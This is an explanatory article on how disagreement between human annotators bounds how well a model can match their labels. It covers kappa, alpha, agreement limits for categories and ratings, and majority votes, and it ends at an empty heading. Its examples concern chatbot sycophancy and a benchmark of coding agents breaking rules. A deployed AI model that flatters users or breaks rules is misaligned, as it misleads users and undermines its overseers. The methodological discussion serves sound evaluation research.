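# Why low agreement between human annotators limits how well a model can match their labels

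## Measuring agreement, and the three claims made about its limit

Much research on language and on AI systems depends on people who read texts and answer questions about them, such as whether a post is hateful, which emotion a sentence expresses, or whether a chatbot's reply flatters the user. These people, called annotators, assign labels or ratings by following a codebook, which is a set of written definitions and rules. Because people are slow and expensive, researchers now often use an LLM judge, a large language model that labels text in place of a person, and check its labels against human ones on a sample. On subjective questions, the human annotators often disagree with each other, and the model then tends to agree poorly with them too. Many researchers have concluded that human disagreement sets an upper limit on how well any model can perform.

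In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) describe a 48-item trial of their codebook for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with the user at the expense of sound judgement. They wrote one item to be "indeterminate". In it, a user says that a paragraph is elegant, if a little abstract, and asks whether the chatbot agrees. The chatbot replies that it "does have an elegant style", then adds that the abstraction may work if the next paragraph supplies concrete stakes, and that readers may otherwise want more detail. Under the codebook, a reply is sycophantic only if the user expresses a view, the reply moves towards that view, and the move makes the reply less sound, for instance by leaving out a correction it needed. Annotators can't settle the last condition because the item doesn't include the paragraph, so they can't tell whether the praise is deserved.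 One careful annotator could call the reply hedged flattery, while another could call it honest and fairly useful.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers average it over all pairs. Percent agreement can be high by luck alone. Two annotators who label at random, each calling 95% of items "not sycophantic", will match on about 90% of all items.

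Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels. The chance term $p_e$ is the share that would match if both annotators kept their own label frequencies but ignored the items. It equals the product of the two annotators' frequencies for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative below that.

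Rare labels lower kappa. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 replies, each marks 50 as sycophantic, and 25 of those are the same replies. They agree on 95% of the replies, but kappa is only about 0.47 because they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance.

| | B: sycophantic | B: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| A: sycophantic | 25 | 25 |
| A: not sycophantic | 25 | 925 |

The two annotators agree on 950 items, or 95%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, about 0.47. If each annotator had instead called half the items sycophantic and they had still agreed on 95%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.90. Many papers still quote the verbal scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels a kappa of 0.47 "moderate" and 0.90 "almost perfect".

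The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement. When annotator A marks a reply as sycophantic, B agrees only half the time, which matters to anyone trying to find the rare sycophantic replies. Nearly all of the 95% agreement comes from replies that neither annotator flagged. The bigger problem with kappa here is that a few labels can change it substantially. In a sample of 200 items with the same proportions, each annotator marks ten replies and they share five. If they shared six, percent agreement would rise by one point and kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.58. If they shared none, they would still agree on 90% of items, but kappa would be about −0.05.

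Figures like these appear regularly in published work. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatic extraction of legal reasoning, one quality scale on which most items received the same score has a kappa of −0.11, even though 78.6% of the scores match exactly and none differ by more than one point. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, compares an LLM judge with human annotators and finds a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving file reads but −0.02 for resource exhaustion, which rarely occurred. Both papers cite a 1990 analysis of this effect by Feinstein and Cicchetti. The effect is common enough in safety work, where most replies are harmless, that *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures.

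Even specialists can get this effect backwards. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 LLM judges, reports that the best judge on MT-Bench had 84.9% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.511, and attributes such gaps to balanced labels. But two equally common labels would give chance agreement of 50%. The reported figures imply about 69%, which points to skewed labels instead.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

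$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha can be used with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items. For the 1,000 replies in the example, it is also about 0.47.

The trial by Li and colleagues shows how percent agreement and alpha can diverge. The three annotators, including two of the paper's authors, agreed pairwise on 80.6% of items about whether the user had expressed a view, and on 87.5% about whether the reply had become less sound. The alphas were much further apart, at 0.46 and 0.72. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 64% on the first question and 55% on the second. The skew in answers to the first question is unsurprising, since Li and colleagues had written most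 of the items to contain a view the chatbot could side with.

Alpha also lets the researcher decide how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. With plain categories, every mismatch counts the same. With ratings, the weight usually grows with the square of the distance, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. A weighted version of kappa does the same for two annotators. This weighting matters a good deal for sycophancy. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, trained raters chose the same point on a four-point severity scale only 53–55% of the time, but their sycophancy ratings were within one point of each other 91.9% of the time. The second figure somewhat overstates their agreement, since raters choosing at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time. The weighted kappas of 0.57 to 0.71 for individual annotators are a fairer summary.

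### Human–human, model–human and model–consensus agreement

Human–human agreement, often called inter-annotator agreement, measures how closely two annotators' labels for the same items match. Model–human agreement measures how closely a model's labels match those of a single annotator. Model–consensus agreement measures how closely a model's labels match the consensus labels, which are the majority votes or average ratings of a panel.

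These measures can differ widely on the same data. Suppose three annotators label the reply about the elegant paragraph, and two call it honest. Only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so human–human agreement on this item is 33%. A model that also calls the reply honest matches two of the three annotators, or 67%, and its agreement with the majority vote is 100%.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports all three quantities. In this study, a user pressed models to accept wrong answers to questions about images. Three of the authors labelled 200 of the resulting items, and the paper compared their labels with those of an automated judge, which took a vote among LLMs. The annotators and the judge decided whether the model's final answer was sycophantic. If the model's reasoning had given way, they also chose one of five categories for where it first did so.

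| | Sycophantic answer, percent agreement | Sycophantic answer, kappa | Where the reasoning gave way, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 93.5–94.5% | 0.86–0.87 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Model–human | 95.5–97.0% | 0.90–0.93 | 0.28–0.48 |
| Model–consensus | 97.5% | 0.94 | 0.48 |

According to the paper, only the human–human and model–human figures are strictly comparable. Each comparison in the last column uses about 50 to 70 items, so the ranges there are rough.

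Many validation studies compare a model's agreement with a consensus label to the agreement between individual annotators. This favours the model, because a vote tends to remove outlying labels. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority label of three annotators on 81.5% of replies, while the annotators matched each other on 75.2%. Those two numbers don't show whether GPT-4o agreed with individual annotators more than they agreed with each other. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes its best models as "approaching the human-human agreement level" because of their agreement with a consensus, which is a weaker result than it sounds. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes the same comparison in its main table, with labels pooled from five experts. It also reports the more appropriate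 figure, the judge's kappa with each expert separately, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) properly compares how often an LLM judge agrees with individual annotators to how often the annotators agree with each other. Six annotators labelled whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two annotators per response. The judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

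### The strong, predictive and exact claims

When researchers write that human agreement is a "ceiling" or "upper bound" for models, they can mean at least three things.

The strong claim is that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argue against this claim, which they express as an inequality in which a model's average agreement with two annotators never exceeds the two annotators' agreement with each other. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is among the studies that report one.

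The predictive claim is looser. It says that model agreement tends to be low where human–human agreement is low. This describes a trend across datasets or labels, so a few exceptions don't refute it, and it sets no upper limit on model agreement. Richie and colleagues suspect that some authors who write "ceiling" mean only the predictive claim, but based on their reading of the literature, they think most mean the strong one.

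The exact claim is that each reference has its own limit, set by how annotators' answers are distributed on each item. An item's label distribution is the share of a given annotator population that would choose each label. If six in ten of that population would call the reply about the elegant paragraph honest, no single label for it can match more than six in ten of them. The agreement limit is the highest expected agreement that any model could reach with a stated reference, and it can be calculated from these distributions. The limit for matching one annotator differs from the limit for matching a panel's vote, and neither has to equal the human–human agreement that papers usually report.

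The strong and exact claims both put a hard limit on how well a model can match the labels, but at different levels. A model whose agreement with the labels exceeds the agreement between human annotators refutes the strong claim but not the exact one.

### How the strong claim became established

Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) made an early version of the claim in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, and were more careful than most who made it later. They studied how well a program could identify the intended meaning of a word in a text, and based their upper bound on the assumption that unreliable human judgements limit "our ability to measure performance". This is a limit on measurement, because past a certain point the test labels are too noisy to show whether a program has improved. They also stressed how much the bound depends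 on the instructions to the judges. An earlier study had found 68% agreement, while their own judges reached 96.8% under quite different conditions.

Other authors dropped the qualification. One paper, quoted in a later review, calls average human agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier".

By 2015 the idea was influencing which datasets researchers built. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2015) introduced 999 word pairs with human ratings of how similar the two words are in meaning. One motive was that models had "reached or surpassed the inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on older datasets, so there was little to learn from further gains, according to what Hill and colleagues called an "established principle". Their main example was WordSim-353, an older collection of rated word pairs. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.713 with the average human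 ratings, against 0.611 between pairs of annotators. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with an average and the second measures agreement between individuals. Hill and colleagues noticed this and calculated the correlation between a single annotator and the average of all the others, a fairer comparison, which came to 0.756. The model had not reached that level, though they judged the remaining gap marginal.

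Richie and colleagues later argued that the older sets could have kept guiding model development, with less need to pay for new ratings. They seem right about the ceiling, but their criticism doesn't address Hill and colleagues' other reason for collecting new ratings, which was that the older ones mixed up similarity with mere association. For example, coffee and cup scored as more similar than car and train.

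Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the strong claim through two literature searches, one by a language-processing researcher and one by a professional search service. They easily found papers that asserted the claim, and they quote six, some by prominent figures in the field. None of the six cited evidence for it, and neither search found a paper that established it. Boguslav and Cohen did find published systems that scored higher than human agreement.

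The correction did not spread widely. Richie and colleagues report that by March 2022 Google Scholar listed seven citations of Boguslav and Cohen, against more than a thousand for SimLex-999. *Consistency is Key* (2023) later cited them for the remark that human agreement "frequently serves as an upper bound for model performance". That sentence describes the practice accurately but does not mention that the cited paper rejects it. Ivan Titov's lecture slides for a language-processing course at the University of Edinburgh still present the agreement rate as an upper bound, or "human ceiling", on a system's accuracy.

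Richie and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the belief has lasted. It makes models look closer to perfect than they are. For decades, most models were also too crude to reach the level of human agreement, so the supposed limit was seldom tested. Finally, human and model agreement tend to rise and fall together, which can look as if human agreement limits model agreement.

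## The limit for category labels

If six in ten people would call the reply about the elegant paragraph honest and the other four would call it sycophantic, the agreement limit for that item is 60%. The same shares determine how often two people agree about the reply, so a limit for models can be derived from human–human agreement.

### The limit for one item

Let $p_y$ be the share of an item's label distribution that falls on label $y$. Inoshita (2026) points out in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that $p_y$ depends on the population of annotators, their guidelines, the context they see and the labels they can choose from. If any of these changes, the limit can change.

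Now draw two annotators independently. The chance that both choose label $y$ is $p_y \times p_y$, so the chance that they agree on some label is

$$a = \sum_y p_y^2$$

For the reply, that is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%.

A model that gives the answer $y$ matches a random annotator with probability $p_y$. The best it can do is to give the most popular answer, which matches with probability

$$m = \max_y p_y$$

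Varying its answer doesn't help a model match people's labels. A model that chose the label "honest" at random 60% of the time and "sycophantic" the rest would behave like another randomly chosen annotator, and would match people only 52% of the time. A model that always gives the popular answer does better because a randomly chosen person sometimes gives an unpopular one.

The limit $m$ is never below the human–human agreement $a$. No share $p_y$ is larger than $m$, so replacing one of the two factors in each $p_y \times p_y$ with $m$ can only increase the sum:

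$$\sum_y p_y^2 \le m \sum_y p_y = m$$

The limit is also never above the square root of $a$. The term $m^2$ is one of the terms in the sum, and the others can't be negative, so $m^2 \le a$. Together,

$$a \le m \le \sqrt{a}$$

For the reply, these figures are 52%, 60% and 72%. The limit equals human–human agreement when annotators all give the same label or split equally between two or more labels.

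### From average agreement to a range of limits

Papers usually report one agreement figure for a whole dataset, $A$, which is the average of $a$ over the items. The limit for the dataset, $L$, is the average of $m$. Since $m$ is at least $a$ on every item, $L$ is at least $A$. The strong claim is therefore backwards. If the annotators are independent draws from one population, human–human agreement is the lowest value the limit can take, though actual models can do worse.

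With two labels, the upper end of the range has a simple formula. An item on which a share $m$ of people give the more popular label has $a = m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Solving for $m$ gives $m = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. This curve gets flatter as $a$ rises, so a mixture of high-agreement and low-agreement items has a lower average limit than a dataset where every item has the average level of agreement. Hence

$$A \le L \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

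| Human–human agreement | Lowest possible limit | Highest possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 68% | 68% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

A dataset's limit is highest when annotators split in the same proportions on every item, and lowest when they are either unanimous or evenly split on each item.

The range is simpler to express in kappa if annotators use the two labels equally often. Chance agreement is then 50%, and two annotators who agree on a fraction $A$ of items have a kappa of $2A-1$. The best possible model's kappa with a single annotator is between that value and its square root. For example, if the human–human kappa is 0.36, the model's limit is between 0.36 and 0.60.

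Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who labeled numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each annotator picked one of two labels at random, and the probability of one label rose with the number along a logistic curve. Their average kappa with each other was 0.16. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 of their labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with them, about twice their agreement with each other, which refutes the strong claim. The exact limit, calculated from the formula that generated the labels, is also 0.35, so the model had no room to improve.

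With more than two labels, the upper end of the range rises a little. For a given $m$, two annotators agree least often when the remaining opinion spreads equally over all the other labels. With $K$ labels, this gives

$$L \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\sqrt{1-\frac{K}{K-1}(1-A)}$$

Cover and Hart proved an equivalent result in 1967 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, a program that labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar item it has seen. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like using one annotator's label to predict another's. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses the same formula to bound how well an eavesdropper can tell which website someone is visiting from encrypted traffic. At 68% agreement, the highest possible limit is 80.0% with two possible labels, 81.4% with three and 82.0% with five. With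 any number of possible labels, it can't exceed the square root of 0.68, or 82.5%.

When a label is rare, its accuracy limit can be high even if the label is hard to predict. Inoshita estimates the lowest possible error for each label in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that annotators tagged with 27 emotions or as neutral. For grief, the lowest possible error is 0.33%, but annotators chose grief only about 0.3% of the time, so a program that never predicted it would do about as well as the best possible model. For "neutral", the estimate is 21.8%, and annotators chose the label 26.2% of the time, so a program that never predicted it would be only about four percentage points worse than the best possible model.

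### Two fixed annotators

In many studies, the same two people label everything, and it is a stretch to treat them as random draws from a population. A cruder bound avoids that assumption. Where the two annotators gave the same label, a model can match both of them. Where they gave different labels, it can match at most one. Its average agreement with the two is therefore at most

$$A \times 1 + (1-A) \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+A}{2}$$

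If two annotators agree on 68% of items, no set of labels can have an average agreement with them above 84%. Copying one annotator's labels reaches this limit, because the copy matches that annotator on every item and the other on 68%.

The argument applies to each item separately, so it also covers studies in which different pairs of annotators label different items. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a pair of annotators labeled each of the 90 responses as breaking a rule or not, and the pairs agreed on 80 of them (88.9%). On each of the ten disputed responses, a judge had to match exactly one annotator, so no judge could have averaged more than 94.4% agreement with the labels. The LLM judge averaged 86.7%, which implies that it contradicted both annotators on seven responses. Anyone trying to raise that average should start with those seven, because the judge's agreement on the disputed ten can't increase.

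Gneiting (2012), in *On the Cover-Hart Inequality*, describes a game in which Alice and Bob both predict the next draw from a population. Bob has seen one earlier draw and uses it as his prediction, while Alice can look at as many draws as she likes. Alice can at best halve Bob's error rate. Whenever Bob's draw differs from the new one, any fixed answer Alice gives must differ from at least one of the two. Both draws come from the same population, so her answer is equally likely to differ from either, and Bob's error rate is at most twice hers. So if two random annotators disagree 32% of the time, even the best model must disagree with a random annotator at least 16% of the time. The inequality also holds for squared error, which matters for graded ratings.

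For random annotators, this bound is looser than the ones above. At 68% agreement on a two-label question, it allows 84%, while the exact range stops at 80%. A model can gain the extra four points only if it can pick up the consistent habits of one of the two annotators or has seen their labels.

Some recent work still treats the level of agreement between humans as the limit. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) studied datasets in which annotators draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. They treated one annotator's boxes as a model's predictions and the other's as the truth, then scored them using mean average precision, a standard measure for this task. On 5,000 images from the LVIS dataset, this gave 62.6 to 67.5 points out of 100, which they treated as an upper bound on model performance. The best model scored 66.8, and they concluded that current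 models have enough capacity for the task.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Mean average precision isn't a simple rate of matching labels, so the formula $(1+A)/2$ doesn't apply to it directly. But for matching rates, agreement between two annotators is the lowest possible limit, and there is no obvious reason why it should be the highest when the task is drawing boxes. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concede that a model could exceed their bound by following a convention that most of the annotators share.

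### Two datasets with the same agreement

The range from 68% to 80% is wide, and average agreement can't show where a dataset falls within it. Of two invented datasets, one falls at 68% and the other at 80%. In both, annotators answer a yes-or-no question and say "yes" half the time overall.

In the 80/20 dataset, annotators split 80% to 20% on every item. The majority answer is "yes" on half of the items and "no" on the other half. Two random annotators agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

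In the mixed dataset, annotators are unanimous on 36% of the items and evenly divided on the other 64%. Two randomly chosen annotators always agree on the unanimous items and agree half the time on the divided ones, so their overall agreement rate is again 0.36 + (0.5 × 0.64) = 0.68, or 68%.

Chance agreement is 50% in both datasets, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36 in both. A paper that reported percent agreement and kappa would give the same figures for each dataset, but the best model matches a random annotator 80% of the time in the 80/20 dataset and 68% of the time in the mixed one. In the mixed dataset, no model can be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other, so the strong claim happens to be true there.

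Three annotators per item wouldn't reveal the difference either, because in both datasets three random annotators would all agree on 52% of the items and split two to one on the rest.

The mixed dataset follows a model from Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), in which annotators always agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. They show that kappa then estimates the share of easy items, provided each label is as common among easy items as among hard ones. This is why a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to 36% unanimous items here. Their support for treating hard items as coin flips comes from a project on metaphor, in which annotators reviewed their own work after four to eight weeks and withdrew some of their labels. They call the model a simplification and suggest that there may be several degrees of difficulty. Real datasets probably fall between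 the two invented ones, with some clear items, some on which annotators lean toward one label, and some on which they are divided.

### Matching a panel's vote

Most benchmarks score models against a majority vote, which has a different limit. In the 80/20 dataset, a panel of three random annotators votes for the popular answer if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

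A model that always gives the popular answer therefore matches the vote on 89.6% of items. With five annotators, the popular answer wins the vote 94.2% of the time. As the panel grows, the share of its members who choose the popular answer gets closer to 80%, so that answer almost always wins and the limit approaches 100%.

In the mixed dataset, adding annotators does not raise the 68% limit. Every panel is unanimous on the 36% of items that are clear. On the divided items, a panel with an odd number of members is equally likely to vote either way, whether it has three or 301, so a model can match the vote by chance on only half of those items.

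How often one person matches the majority vote also depends on the dataset. In the 80/20 dataset, one person gives the popular answer 80% of the time, and a majority of three others gives it 89.6% of the time. The person and the majority match when both give the popular answer or both give the unpopular one, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8%.

| Reference | Best model, 80/20 dataset | One other person, 80/20 dataset | Best model, mixed dataset | One other person, mixed dataset |
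|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of nine | 98.0% | 78.8% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of a very large odd panel | nearly 100% | nearly 80% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

A model can match a consensus label when annotators vary around a shared answer, because voting averages out the variation. If opinion is evenly divided, there is no shared answer, so the result of the vote is random and no model can predict it better than chance.

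The person in the table has to be someone outside the panel. If researchers instead compare each member of a three-person panel with a vote that includes that member's own label, the members match the vote 84% of the time in both datasets. In the mixed dataset, that is 16 points above the best possible model, but only because each annotator helped decide the vote. Researchers who measured human performance this way could conclude that their model was far below human level when it was as good as it could be.

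It takes a large panel to identify a narrow majority reliably. If opinion on an item splits 60/40, as for the reply about the elegant paragraph, the majority vote of a three-person panel matches the popular answer 65% of the time. That rises to 68% with five people and only 85% with 25, and it takes about a hundred to reach 98%. Most projects can afford only three to five annotators per item, so their labels will often reflect the minority view on items like this. When they do, a model that has correctly learned what most people think will be marked wrong.

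Another option is to test models only on items where all annotators agreed, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend. Two annotators are not enough for this. In the mixed dataset they agree on 68% of the items, but nearly half of those agreements are coin flips that happened to match, and the best model would get only 76% of the agreed labels right. With five unanimous annotators, it would get 95% right. But only 40% of the items would remain, and a score on them doesn't measure how a model handles the questions that divide people.

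This filtering can save data that a researcher would otherwise throw away. In one of their examples, five annotators label 1,000 items and all agree on 660. Kappa would most likely be about 0.64, just below the 0.67 that many projects require. But they calculate, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the unanimous labels are coin flips.

### What independence requires

The limits based on $p$ rely on two assumptions, either of which can fail: that each label is an independent draw from the item's label distribution, and that the model has no information about who is labelling.

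Annotators who talk to each other can agree far more often than $\sum_y p_y^2$. If two people discuss items on which opinion is evenly divided between two labels and settle on joint answers, they agree on 100% of those items, but a model would match them only half the time. Human–human agreement is then no longer a lower bound on the limit, and high agreement is little evidence that the labels are predictable. Similarly, if panel members influence one another or share a misreading of the codebook, a vote of nine may carry no more information than a vote of three.

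Annotators with settled but different habits cause the opposite error. If a strict annotator and a lenient one agree on only 40% of yes-or-no items, the formula for two labels requires the square root of a negative number. The formula assumes independent draws from one population, which would agree at least half the time on average. The impossible result is a sign that the two annotators aren't interchangeable. The bound for fixed annotators still applies and gives 70%. A model given the identity of each item's annotator could exceed 70% by learning both sets of habits.

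### The square-root bound on annotator accuracy

A similar square root appears in a bound on people rather than models. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that each item has a true label, $\ell_\star$, which nobody can observe. They ask how often the average annotator gives it. For $K$ annotators with labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, they prove that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_\star) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

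The proof requires the annotators to be positively correlated, meaning that one being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is at least that product. Averaging over all pairs shows that the average agreement is at least the square of the average accuracy.

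The correlation assumption is reasonable, because people tend to get the same easy items right and the same hard ones wrong. Xu and colleagues checked it on two tasks with known answers, in which ten paid annotators picked the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. Accuracy on colours was 83.6% overall and 85.0% when another annotator was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

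If the annotators are independent draws from one population, the square-root bound also follows from the limit for a single item, without a separate assumption about correlation. The share of people who give the true label can't exceed the share who give the most popular label, and that can't exceed $\sqrt{a}$.

The two results differ because the double sum in the theorem includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. This loosens the bound considerably when there are few annotators. For two people who agree on 68% of items, the theorem gives a bound of 91.7%, while the square root of 0.68 is 82.5%. Xu and colleagues also define a version without the self-comparisons, which they use in most of their analysis because it is closer to the accuracies they measured.

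The tighter bound is an approximation and can fail. If one of the two annotators is always right and the other agrees with them 68% of the time, their average accuracy is 84%, which is above the tighter bound of 82.5%. The correlation assumption still holds in this case, so it guarantees only the looser bound.

The choice of bound affects which models count as better than people. Xu and colleagues compare their upper bound on human accuracy with a model's agreement with the aggregated labels. They also assume that where the aggregated label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one, which lets them treat that agreement as a minimum for the model's accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that five annotators each sorted into entailment, contradiction or neutral, the tighter, approximate bound on human accuracy is 87.9% and the guaranteed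 one is 90.4%. The model SemBERT scored 91.9%, above both bounds. An earlier model scored 89.9%, above only the tighter one, so calling it superhuman depends on the approximation.

The limits for matching one annotator and for matching a vote can be far apart, as the SNLI figures also show. A tighter bound of 87.9% implies that pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time. If their labels were independent draws, no model could match a single annotator on more than about 87% of items, yet SemBERT matched the aggregated label on 91.9%.

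The theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes a true label that exists apart from what people think, so it is harder to apply to questions such as whether a reply flatters the user. The limit based on $\max p$ depends only on how many people would give each answer, so it applies whether or not a question has a right answer.

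## The limit for graded ratings

Many codebooks ask for a rating instead of a category, such as how flattering a reply is on a scale from 1 to 7. Annotators rarely give exactly the same rating, so researchers often measure agreement with a correlation, which is high when two sets of ratings rise and fall together across items. The agreement limit again involves a square root, which gives the limit itself if annotators' errors are independent, rather than only the top of a range as it did for category labels.

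### A shared value plus error

Let $t_i$ be the average rating that the whole annotator population would give item $i$. Annotator $j$ departs from that average by an error $e_{ij}$, so the rating is

$$x_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij}$$

"Error" here means any departure from the average, including a considered difference of opinion. The errors average zero on every item and are independent between annotators.

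The reliability of a single annotator's ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the shared values:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Two annotators' ratings are correlated only because both depend on $t$, so if their errors are equally large, the correlation between the ratings is also $\rho_1$. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability without observing $t$.

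A perfect predictor would output $t_i$ for every item. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives a short proof of how well it would do. The covariance between $t$ and $t + e$ is just the variance of $t$, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(t, x) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\rho_1}$$

If annotators correlate at 0.25 with each other, a perfect predictor correlates at 0.50 with each of them. Noise in one annotator's ratings halves the correlation, and comparing two annotators halves it twice because both sets of ratings are noisy.

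For a real model $f$ whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors,

$$\mathrm{corr}(f, x) = \mathrm{corr}(f, t) \times \sqrt{\rho_1}$$

The first factor can't exceed 1, so no such model can beat the perfect predictor.

Charles Spearman published this relationship in 1904, in a paper that also introduced the theory of reliability, according to a biographical chapter from the PMC Lab. His "correction for attenuation" divides an observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_1}$ to estimate what the correlation would be if the ratings had no noise. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states that more observations won't remove the effect, so when annotating, rating more items doesn't raise the limit, although collecting more ratings per item does.

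Spearman's full correction accounts for noise in both the human ratings and the model's scores, which matters if a model gives different scores each time it runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this correction to networks that predict how authentic people find an image. It measures each network's reliability as the average correlation between the predictions of ten separately trained versions. The limit is then the square root of the product of human and model reliability. Averaging several runs of an LLM judge can reduce the noise in its scores without new human ratings.

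### Averaging several annotators

Averaging $k$ annotators leaves the shared value unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. A perfect predictor's correlation with the panel's average is $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. Another annotator from the same population, who is not on the panel, has a lower correlation of $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_k}$ because their own ratings also contain noise.

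| Annotators averaged | Reliability of the average | Perfect predictor | One other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Very many | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 0.50 |

An average rating becomes more stable as the panel grows, even on an evenly divided item, where a majority vote would stay unpredictable. If half the population would rate a reply 1 and the other half 7, a large panel's average will be close to 4. A model can learn to predict that average, even though no annotator would give the reply a 4.

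Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, applied the formula to very noisy ratings. They collected 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel at the places shown in 494 street photographs. When they split each photograph's ratings into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.356. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability is 0.525 for the full panels and about 0.14 for a single rating. The limit is then about 0.37 against one rating, 0.78 against the average of ten and 0.87 against the average of twenty. Parkinson and colleagues report a limit of 0.737 for the full panels, although the square root of 0.525 is 0.725.

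Their model, which rated the streets from computer-written captions, reached 0.262. A second version did much better on a benchmark but reached 0.250 on the same photographs. Parkinson and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that the same external constraint limited both models. Disagreement between annotators can't be that constraint, because the limit it set was nearly three times as high as these scores. The two models' predictions also correlated at just 0.155, so averaging them on a common scale would have raised the score to about 0.34. The training set of just 49 images from elsewhere, which the paper also mentions, is a more likely constraint.

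Uto applied the same reasoning to essay scores, where the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa. This is approximately the correlation multiplied by a penalty for any difference in average or spread between the two sets of scores. Scoring every essay two points too high, for example, would lower kappa but not the correlation. If the model's average and spread match those of the ratings, the limit for kappa is also about $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. In Uto's noisiest simulation, this formula gave a limit of 0.806, and predictions equal to the true scores reached a kappa of 0.797.

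ELLIPSE is a collection of essays by English learners. Two annotators from a trained pool of 26 scored each essay on six aspects of writing, and their scores had an average kappa of 0.50 across the six. Uto estimated that, against the average of the two annotators' scores, another annotator would reach 0.58 and a perfect predictor would reach 0.82. A model based on the language model BERT reached 0.54, which is higher than the agreement between the two annotators, slightly below the estimate for another annotator, and well below the estimated limit of 0.82.

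### Unequal panels and ρ-Perfect

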